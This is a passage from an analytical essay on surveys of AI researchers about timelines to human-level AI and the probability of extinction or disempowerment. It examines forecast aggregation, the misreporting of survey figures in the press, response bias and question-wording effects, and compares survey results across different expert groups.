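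Such a band narrows as the sample grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, however much people disagree. Suppose the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question had given the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 95% in equal shares. The average would be 34%, with a confidence interval of about 33% to 36%. Nobody's answer would fall within that interval, and the nearest ones, 10% and 60%, would each be about 25 points from the average. The interval would therefore not show the range of expert opinion, which would run from 2% to 95%.

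Adamczewski replaced the band with one that covers the middle half of the individual curves. He chose the middle half because a band covering 95% of them would have filled almost the whole chart. For 2048, with both questions pooled, his band runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by then below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103 it runs from 25% to 100%.

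Some of that width comes from the questionnaire. The pooled answers combine forecasts about tasks with forecasts about occupations, and answers given as years with answers given as probabilities. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. But the raw answers vary widely even among people who saw the same wording. Among respondents who gave a probability for HLMI within 20 years, the median was 30%, and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%.

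His suggested phrase "the median expert thinks" also needs some care. No respondent answered a question about 2048 or 2103, and the median expert for one year may be far from the median for another.

### One combined date or two

Adamczewski pools the questions largely because of how people use the results. He expects a single date to spread whatever the survey team does, and thinks that publishing two lets readers pick the one that suits them. His count of citing works supports this. Of the first 20 that Google Scholar listed for the preprint, seven gave at least one of the dates; six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Most of the other 13 gave no figures from the survey.

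Seven works are a small sample, but the result is lopsided. If each of the six writers who gave one date had chosen it by coin toss, all six would have chosen HLMI about once in 64 times. They need not have been looking for the more dramatic number, because HLMI also comes first in the abstract and more than twice as many people answered that question. Still, readers of those six works had no sign that hundreds of researchers, answering nearly the same question, had given a date in the next century.

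He also argues from consistency. Grace and colleagues pool respondents who gave years with those who gave probabilities, although the two groups' HLMI dates are 17 years apart. Anyone who objects to combining answers to different wordings would have to split those results too. This is a good argument, but the cases differ because both halves of the HLMI sample had the same definition and preamble, and the FAOL group had neither.

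Pooling also requires a choice of weights, which the data do not determine. Adamczewski weights the two questions equally by resampling the FAOL answers until they count for as much as the HLMI answers, but equal weighting has no special justification. If he had counted every respondent once, the 1,714 HLMI answers would have outweighed the 774 FAOL answers, and the 50% date would be about 2068 instead of 2081, using the mean and the same straight-line reading as before.

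If a publication has room for only one date, the pooled date is less misleading than the HLMI date alone because it includes the people who gave the later answer. If there is room for two, the separate dates, 2047 and 2116, are more useful because they show that the forecast depends heavily on the question's wording. Readers can't see that from the pooled date, 2073. Adamczewski himself wants the separate results to stay available.

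### Why an average of good forecasts can be a poor forecast

Statisticians have shown that averaging well-calibrated forecasts can give a probability too close to 50%. Suppose an event is as likely as not, and two forecasters each see an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each will say 80% or 20%, and each will be perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%. But the two clues together give odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time.

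The average is not extreme enough because it does not account for the forecasters knowing different things. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that averaging two or more distinct, calibrated probability forecasts, with any positive weights, always produces a forecast that is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too far from 0% and 100%. The other two rules, the median and the geometric mean of odds, do not help here because they also combine two 80% forecasts into 80%.

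Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to whole curves and found that averaging tends to widen a forecast. For forecasts of a date, the variance of the averaged distribution equals the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their mean dates, so disagreement between experts adds to the combined forecast's uncertainty. The combined curve will therefore be too wide if each expert's curve already has the right width. But if the experts are overconfident and their curves are too narrow, the extra width is a useful correction, which helps explain why the linear pool has done well in practice.

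AI researchers may well be overconfident. In the forum discussion *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, one reader objected that at least a quarter of the experts were 100% sure of automation by 2103, and doubted that they were really experts. Another thought that someone might write 0% to mean a very small chance, but was unlikely to write 100% to mean 90%. Nobody answered a question about 2103, so the complaint is partly about the curves. But respondents did write 100% for nearer dates, including more than a quarter of those who gave a probability that machines could replace retail salespeople within 50 years.

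If the average is too close to 50%, an analyst can extremize it, which means moving it further from 50%. The simplest way is to raise the odds to a power greater than one. Squaring odds of 1 to 4 gives 1 to 16, so 20% becomes 6%, and 80% becomes 94%. A probability of 50% doesn't change, so this would leave the 2047 headline date where it is, but it would move the 20% date later and the 80% date earlier, much as using the median does.

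How far to extremize the average depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) finds that extremizing is likely to help more when they share little or none. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because the members know a great deal and work together. AI researchers do not work as one team, but they draw on the same published research and have tried the same products, so strong extremizing is hard to justify for this survey.

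Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a more flexible correction, the beta-transformed linear pool. It passes the average through an adjustable curve with two parameters, α and β, and leaves the average unchanged when both equal one. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that analysts can estimate these parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. A weather service can do that with years of daily temperatures, but there are no observed outcomes for HLMI or FAOL, so any correction to those curves would be a guess.

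### Thousands of respondents and far fewer independent opinions

The usual argument for large surveys goes back to Francis Galton, who in 1907 reported on a contest at an English fair. According to Dietrich and List, around 800 people guessed the weight of an ox, and the median guess was 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. Individual guesses were much further off on average, but the errors cancelled out. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) says such results depend on people's judgments being largely unbiased and independent of one another. It adds that when people can see each other's predictions, their answers become more alike and the crowd can become less accurate.

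The effect of dependence is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let a be the variance of each expert's error, and let c be the part that every pair of experts has in common (the covariance of their errors). The expected squared error of the average of N experts is then

c + (a − c)/N.

The second term shrinks towards zero as more people answer, but the first does not. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the first term as a constant loss due to correlation. If c is zero, a thousand experts are a thousand times better than one by this measure. If c equals a, they all make the same error, and *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds that experts after the first add nothing.

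Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express the loss as the smaller number of independent sources that would be just as informative. In the simple case, where r = c/a is the correlation between any two experts' errors, that number is N/(1 + (N − 1)r), which never exceeds 1/r. If r is only 0.1, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 are about as informative as ten independent experts, and so are the 461 who answered in 2022. On that assumption, nearly quadrupling the sample hardly improved the forecast's accuracy, although it made the confidence interval much narrower.

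The real value of r is unknown and cannot be estimated from the survey, because the scatter of the answers depends on a − c, the part of the error that people do not share. If every respondent's date were 20 years too early, the answers would be as scattered as they are now, and the band around the average would be just as narrow. Wide disagreement is therefore not evidence that the errors are independent.

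The value of r is probably well above zero. The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years in fourteen months, which is hard to explain unless many researchers were reacting to the same few events. The form of the question also shifts the answers of everyone who receives it in the same direction, and adding respondents doesn't reduce that shift. Only 7.6% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The rest presumably relied more on what they had read or heard from colleagues.

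Some respondents may have read about earlier rounds of the same survey. According to AI Impacts, the paper on the 2016 results was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, and invitations to later surveys linked to past ones. There is no evidence on how many people followed the links or remembered the dates, but anyone who did had seen the group's previous answer before giving their own, unlike the entrants in Galton's contest.

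High correlation between experts' errors does support the rule that Grace and colleagues used. In the model of *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, when experts are nearly calibrated and their errors are strongly correlated, the best combined forecast is numerically close to a linear pool. The result is different if the experts fall into independent camps. For that case, *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* recommends averaging within each camp and then taking a weighted average of the camps, so that a camp does not dominate just because it is large. The two clusters in the FAOL answers might be such camps, although they could equally be two ways of reading the question.

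The same arithmetic can help decide whom to survey next. With r at 0.1, adding another thousand authors from the same six venues would raise the equivalent number of independent experts from 9.95 to 9.97. Adding one equally skilled forecaster whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise it to about 11.

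## The 5% extinction figure: from questionnaire to political debate

The AI Impacts survey also asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In 2023 the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. By then, campaigners had turned a result from the 2022 round into the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. The proportion is still fairly accurate, but the claim misdescribes who answered and what they were asked.

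### Four questions about the worst outcome

The 2023 survey asked all respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The best outcome was "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Near the end, each respondent also got one of three questions at random. The basic version asked how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome, but caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a limit of 100 years to the basic version. The table shows Grace and colleagues' results.

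| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, basic version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(In one place the journal article has "greater than 10%" instead of "at least". That must be a slip, because if 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would be above 10% too.)

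The team included disempowerment to cover futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says there is some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

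The second version's median was twice the basic version's in both 2022 and 2023. It should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The medians exaggerate the difference. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents choose 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more to the basic version and 51% did to the second, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. If the effect is real, it is probably because a disaster is easier to imagine when the question includes a cause.

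The question about five outcomes had the lowest share, although "extremely bad" is at least as broad as the wording of the other three questions. Respondents may have assigned less probability to the worst outcome because they also had to assign some to the good ones. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

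On that question, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median does not reflect this change because it was 5% in both years, as in 2016. Researchers became somewhat less worried about the worst outcome during the same fourteen months in which their date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier.

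### How 162 answers became "half of AI researchers"

For the 2022 round, the team wrote to 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 replied. According to Sundin's (2023) fact-check for the news site Warp News, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, 162 of them answered the question about loss of control, and exactly half of those, 81, gave a probability of 10% or more. Another 149 people answered the basic version, and their median answer was 5%.

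The result reached a large audience in March 2023 through *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a *New York Times* essay by the historian Yuval Harari and two founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They then cited the survey and argued that technology companies were racing "to put all of humanity on that plane". A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark made a similar argument in *TIME*, with an asteroid in place of the plane. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), he wrote that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. The technology news site Futurism repeated the sentence. Harris also made the figure a main argument in a popular talk,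 and Sundin quotes a third wording from Harris's website.

| Source | Who gave at least 10% | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 survey | 81 of 162 conference authors | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Human inability to control advanced AI |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction, with disempowerment in brackets | Future AI systems |
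| Harris's website | "Half of AI researchers" | Extinction | Human inability to control AI |
| Tegmark | "Half of AI researchers" | Extinction | AI |

The *New York Times* essay is the only one of the three to mention disempowerment, but it leaves out loss of control. Its readers would think the figure answers the basic question, whose median answer was half as high. It also gives the number of people who took the whole survey instead of the number who answered this question. Harris's website mentions loss of control but reduces the outcome to extinction. Tegmark's sentence omits both qualifications. Leaving out disempowerment matters more for his comparison, because the asteroid he describes would kill everyone, while a respondent who gave 10% may have been thinking mainly of a future in which people are alive but powerless.

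Sundin correctly objects that the campaigners picked the version with the higher median, but another result from 2022 partly supports them. On the question about five outcomes, 48% of the 559 people who answered gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. "About half of respondents" was a fair summary of that round, but "half of AI researchers" goes further than the data, since five in six of those invited did not reply. The version the campaigners picked also had only 162 answers, so sampling error alone gives a range of 42% to 58%.

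The plane comparison is weaker than the figure it relies on. Sundin points out that nobody had a blueprint for the kind of AI in question, and compares the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. The survey also selected respondents based on their conference papers, whether or not they had helped build the leading companies' systems.

The campaigners wanted AI development to slow down, but the survey's respondents were divided on pace. In 2023 the team asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Researchers can evidently see a real chance of catastrophe without wanting a slowdown. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of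 AI research. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016, which is more direct guidance for a legislator than a probability of extinction.

### "A 5% chance" in the press

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, the usual headline figure changed from 10% to 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines as variations on one theme, that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. In the Gizmodo article *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, Zeff (2024) attributed this figure to a survey of "the leading AI scientists". Such wording makes a median sound like a joint finding, although the respondents disagreed widely.

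The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) was closer to the data because it reported that a majority of respondents gave 5% or more. But it too left out disempowerment, and it wrongly described 2047 as the date by which AI would have an even chance of outperforming people on the survey's 39 sample tasks, rather than on every task.

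AI Impacts' own announcement, which DailyAI quotes, used the accurate phrase "human extinction or similar". The team was less careful in the journal article, where the heading above these results is "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

### Legislators and named insiders

The Washington Examiner linked the survey to the European Union's AI Act and to the meetings with experts that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had held in the autumn of 2023. It named no legislator who had cited the figure.

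In September 2026 two members of Congress responded to statements by individual AI researchers instead of survey results. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded that even the people who build AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", and promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Greg Casar called the situation an emergency and demanded hearings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared Hubinger's estimate with those of other prominent people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%) and Elon Musk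 (up to 20%).

Hubinger's figure is a much stronger claim than the similar one from the survey, because it covers only ten years and only extinction. The survey's questions covered a hundred years or had no time limit, so a respondent could answer 10% and still think the next decade fairly safe.

When an estimate comes from a named person, a committee can call that person as a witness and ask for their reasons. But the press quotes people partly because their views are striking, so a list of quoted estimates does not show what a typical researcher thinks. A survey can show this if the people who answer it are typical.

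### Who answered, and who did not

Sundin's main complaint is that only 162 of the 4,271 people invited answered the 2022 question, a response rate of about 4%. The rate is that low partly because five in six of the people invited did not reply, which could bias the result, and partly because questions were assigned at random, which makes the sample smaller but no less typical. In 2023 four times as many people answered the same question, and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%. Grace adds that 95% of the 2023 respondents answered one of the three extinction questions, and 97% answered the question about five outcomes.

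Her defence is weaker for the 2022 round, which the campaigners cited. Only 73% of respondents finished that survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If everyone who left early would have answered less than 10%, the share answering 10% or more would fall from about half to about 36%. The early departures probably had little effect on the result, since the 2023 round had very few and produced almost the same share.

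The overall response rate in 2023 was 15%. Grace and colleagues reply that this is normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A later survey of AI researchers, of similar size, had a response rate of 4%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be heavily biased. On the basic question, 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If nobody who ignored the invitation would have done so, the true share among those invited would be 7%. Under the milder assumption that researchers who see a risk of at least 10% were twice as likely to take part as the others, it would be about 31%.

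Much therefore depends on whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Those 492 saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety probably took part at a higher rate, but thinks there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

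Her best evidence comes from respondents at the other end of that scale, who had thought about these impacts "very little" (defined in the survey as having no memory of thinking about them) or "a little" (having had a few conversations). Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour promoting their view of it, so campaigners probably do not explain the 5%.

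This answers the charge of bias, but it makes the number less informative about the risk. A person who can't remember thinking about a question has little basis for giving a probability. If 5% is also what people write when they have no idea, the agreement between the two groups may be partly a coincidence.

Conversely, some people stay away because they dislike the subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined. In 2024 Grace invited non-respondents to give their reasons. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. From this she guesses that at most about a tenth of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions. If a tenth do, and all of them would have answered 0%, the share giving an extremely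 bad outcome at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%, assuming the other non-respondents resemble the respondents.

Other differences between the groups are small or point the other way. Women were a third less likely than average to respond and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, suspects that junior people answer more often because they get less email. Even if she is right, the effect on the results was probably small, because answers about extremely bad outcomes differed little by seniority.

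### The organisers and their questions

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies the movement's campaigns, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with its influence. Grace replies that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. In 2022 she sent invitations under various names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. The response rate was 8% or 9% for every logo, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

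The team also registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers. These steps make it hard to distort the results, but they do not affect the choice of questions. A 2019 survey led by other researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, offers an outside comparison. It covered authors from the same two conferences as the 2022 round, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

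Dietterich objects that many of the questions take the perspective of people who expect doom, and that some require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. The second objection does not explain the high figures, because only the question about five outcomes makes that assumption, and it had the lowest share of respondents giving at least 10%. The first has more support in the data, because the shares were higher when the question offered only a catastrophe. The difference between 38% and 47% roughly measures this effect, although the wording of the outcome also differed.

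Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complains that the survey never specified how extinction would happen. He and others fear that speculation about extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Grace answers that half the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. 86% of respondents thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, so the results don't suggest that AI researchers neglect everyday risks.

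Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and Grace does not claim that they did. She thinks the survey matters because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The answers refute that assumption even if every number is a guess. Her argument supports the modest claim that many AI researchers do not dismiss the danger, but not the claim that the chance of extinction is 5%.

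### The "1 in X" experiment

None of these replies addresses the possibility that people write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. The evidence for it comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, they first gave ten examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X", and the median answer was 1 in 30 million.

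The second answer, one in 30 million, is about 600,000 times lower than the first, 2%. Out of eight billion people, 2% is 160 million and one in 30 million is about 270. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says such ratios matter because anyone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the damage it would do will get a result that is too large or too small by the same factor as the probability.

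Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the AI Impacts figure has this problem. A respondent who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny number. She knows of no other study that has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable. She also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk would give the lowest numbers, because they would have already seen such examples. In the survey, their estimates were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher.

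The first of these arguments is weak because it applies equally well to the college graduates, who could also have entered 0% or 1% if they had meant 1 in 30 million, yet their median was 2%. The experiment suggests that many of them had no definite number in mind and took their sense of scale from the form. Grace's argument about people who have thought more is better, but they too answered in percentages, so we can't tell from their answers how they would have responded in another format.

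Grace and colleagues expect AI researchers to be less susceptible to the effect because they are more used to numbers than most graduates. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker among researchers would still change the figure several hundredfold.

The lower numbers have problems too. Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the form of the answer at the same time, and several of the examples were extremely rare events that may have pulled the estimates down. The "1 in X" form is also easy to misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A worried respondent who made this mistake would enter a very large X and so report a very low risk. But the article also notes that percentages are awkward below 1%, where they need decimals,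 so neither form is clearly better for a risk that some people put at 10% and others at almost zero.

AI Impacts already assigns versions of its questions at random and could test this on AI researchers. Some respondents would give percentages after seeing the rare examples, and others would answer "1 in X" without them. The objection would be much weaker if the median stayed near 5% in both groups, whereas a thousandfold drop would lower the headline figure to 1 in 20,000.

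## Who is asked: three surveys of different expert groups

The AI Impacts figures describe researchers who publish at a few leading venues. Between 2024 and 2026, three other teams surveyed different groups of AI experts. Depending on which survey they read, a reader could conclude that almost no AI researchers worry about extinction, that most doubt today's methods can produce AGI, or that AGI is about seven years away. The results differ partly because the groups hold different opinions and partly because the teams asked for different kinds of answer.

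| Group | When | Answers | Form of the answers | Prominent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers (University College London) | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | Categories and free text | 3% worry most about existential risk |
| Members of a professional association (AAAI) | 2024–25 | 475, fewer on each topic | Categories | 76% think scaling up current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI |
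| AI safety leaders at a private summit | February 2026 | 59 published | Years and probabilities | 50% chance of AGI by 2033 |

### How each team found its respondents

The University College London (UCL) team, social scientists who study science and technology, started from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. They collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories (AI, machine learning, computer vision and language), found 165,226 authors, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. Their list is broader than AI Impacts' and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and some social scientists who study AI. The team first published its results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

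*What are AI researchers worried about?*, a later paper by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 of those, or about 4% of the people invited. AI Impacts had a 15% response rate in 2023, but it paid respondents and the UCL team did not. The team assumes some self-selection, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical of the field. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

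The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its own community for a report on the future of AI research. Its president, Francesca Rossi, had chosen 24 experienced researchers to write the report, including Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. Of the 475 people who answered, about a fifth were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 53% were in North America. The report's introduction does not give the number of people invited, so the response rate cannot be calculated from it. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered questions on reasoning, and 31% answered questions on robots and other AI with a physical body.

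The safety leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism for leaders in the field of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). The organisers surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The invitations favour people who are concerned about the danger, and so does choice of career, since people who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to work on it. One critic guessed that the invited circle represents about 30% of thinking on AI safety, and complained that attendees had been told to read memos promoting certain priorities. An organiser accepted the first point for an event on this subject, but thought that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

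Müller and Bostrom's survey had the same kind of selection, since many of its respondents were attendees of AGI conferences. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) contrasts those attendees with Fellows of AAAI, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When another researcher asked the Fellows when advanced AI would arrive, none chose the next ten years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". The article warns that the two surveys are difficult to compare, but the contrast led to its own survey seeking out experts who did not specialise in AGI.

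The four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 barely changed its date for HLMI, so changing the sample does not always change the forecast. The new venues attracted much the same kind of researcher as the old ones, whereas people go to an AGI conference or a summit on existential risk partly because of what they already believe about AI. Recruiting through conferences can also leave out researchers who focus on present-day harms. Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that AI Impacts had still not included the two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, and these researchers are also unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

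### What the AAAI result implies about dates

AAAI asked its members whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Scaling up roughly means building larger systems of the same kind with more data and computing power. According to the report, 76% of respondents thought this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported this finding as the view of 76% of 475 respondents and attributed it to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers. The panel had 24 members, and far fewer than 475 people may have answered the question, because the topics were optional. Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160, and most of those in the chapter on AI agents to whole numbers out of 167. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, about 120 people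 gave the answer that made headlines.

The press also used the result as evidence about dates. A Fortune (2025) report began with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that AGI might arrive as early as 2026. It then cited sceptics, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, and concluded that most academics seemed to agree with LeCun. That conclusion is fair, since anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches will work must also doubt that scaling language models alone will. But the result doesn't refute Altman's or Amodei's claims about timing, because AAAI's question named no year.

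Suppose a member sees a 20% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2035 and, if it does not, a 50% chance that researchers will find a better method that succeeds by then. She would tick "unlikely" on AAAI's form, yet her overall probability of AGI by 2035 is 20% + (80% × 50%) = 60%. A colleague who expects scaling to succeed, but only after fifty years of building bigger computers, would tick "likely" despite expecting AGI much later.

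The answers are still weak evidence for later dates. If AGI needs a new idea, nobody knows how long finding it will take. But many of AAAI's respondents seem to have had an older idea in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Researchers who work on symbolic methods could doubt that scaling is enough and still be optimistic about combining the two.

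The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. AAAI's report mentions "large reasoning models" among the research meant to make language models more reliable. Respondents might disagree about whether such a model is today's approach on a larger scale or the new idea that was missing.

When the UCL team asked respondents whether they agreed that AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that this question had no timeline either, and that the team left AGI undefined. The result is compatible with AAAI's 76%, since a person can believe both that AGI will come eventually and that scaling won't produce it.

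### The safety leaders' dates

Only the summit organisers asked respondents to name a year. They defined AGI as one or more AI systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Among the 48 people who answered an optional question about when the chance would reach 25%, the median was 2030. Some said that including physical jobs had pushed their dates later. One said they would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work done on a computer.

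The organisers took much of their wording from AI Impacts' question about full automation of labor (FAOL), including the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The safety leaders' date, 2033, is 83 years earlier than the headline FAOL date of 2116, but the two were calculated differently: 2033 is the median of the years people entered, while 2116 comes from averaged curves. Among the conference authors whom AI Impacts asked for years, the median wait for an even chance of FAOL was 70 years, which gives 2093. For HLMI, the version about tasks, it was 20 years, which gives 2043. By this measure, the safety leaders' date is 60 years earlier than the conference authors' date for FAOL and 10 years earlier than their date for HLMI.

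The remaining gap reflects differences in definition and timing, not just the sample. The summit's definition requires 90% of roles rather than every occupation, so it leaves out the hardest tenth, which may take longest. Its respondents also answered more than two years later. Conference authors might have given a much earlier date by 2026, given how far the FAOL date moved between 2022 and 2023. Safety leaders probably expect AGI sooner than most researchers, but these surveys cannot show by how much.

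### A median of 25% and a median of 5%

The organisers also asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. AI Impacts' closest question, which covered the next 100 years, had a median answer of 5%. None of the 59 safety leaders answered less than 5%, so their lowest answer was about the same as the conference authors' median. Nine answered 70% or more.

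The organisers' question did not mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or a pandemic in their answers. One wrote that they worried about routes to extinction such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survive. The 25% is therefore not these 59 people's estimate of the probability that AI will kill everyone.

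It is hard to tell whether studying the risk made the safety leaders worried or whether they were worried already and chose to study it for that reason, so their study of it is not a clear reason to trust their estimates more. AI Impacts found little difference between respondents who had thought more about the subject and the rest, so thinking about it more probably isn't enough to raise an estimate from 5% to 25%. Selection probably explains more of the difference, although few conference authors can have thought about the subject as much as the summit's attendees.

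### Whether a top worry measures the same thing as a probability

The UCL results seem to contradict both medians. 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks overall, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs.

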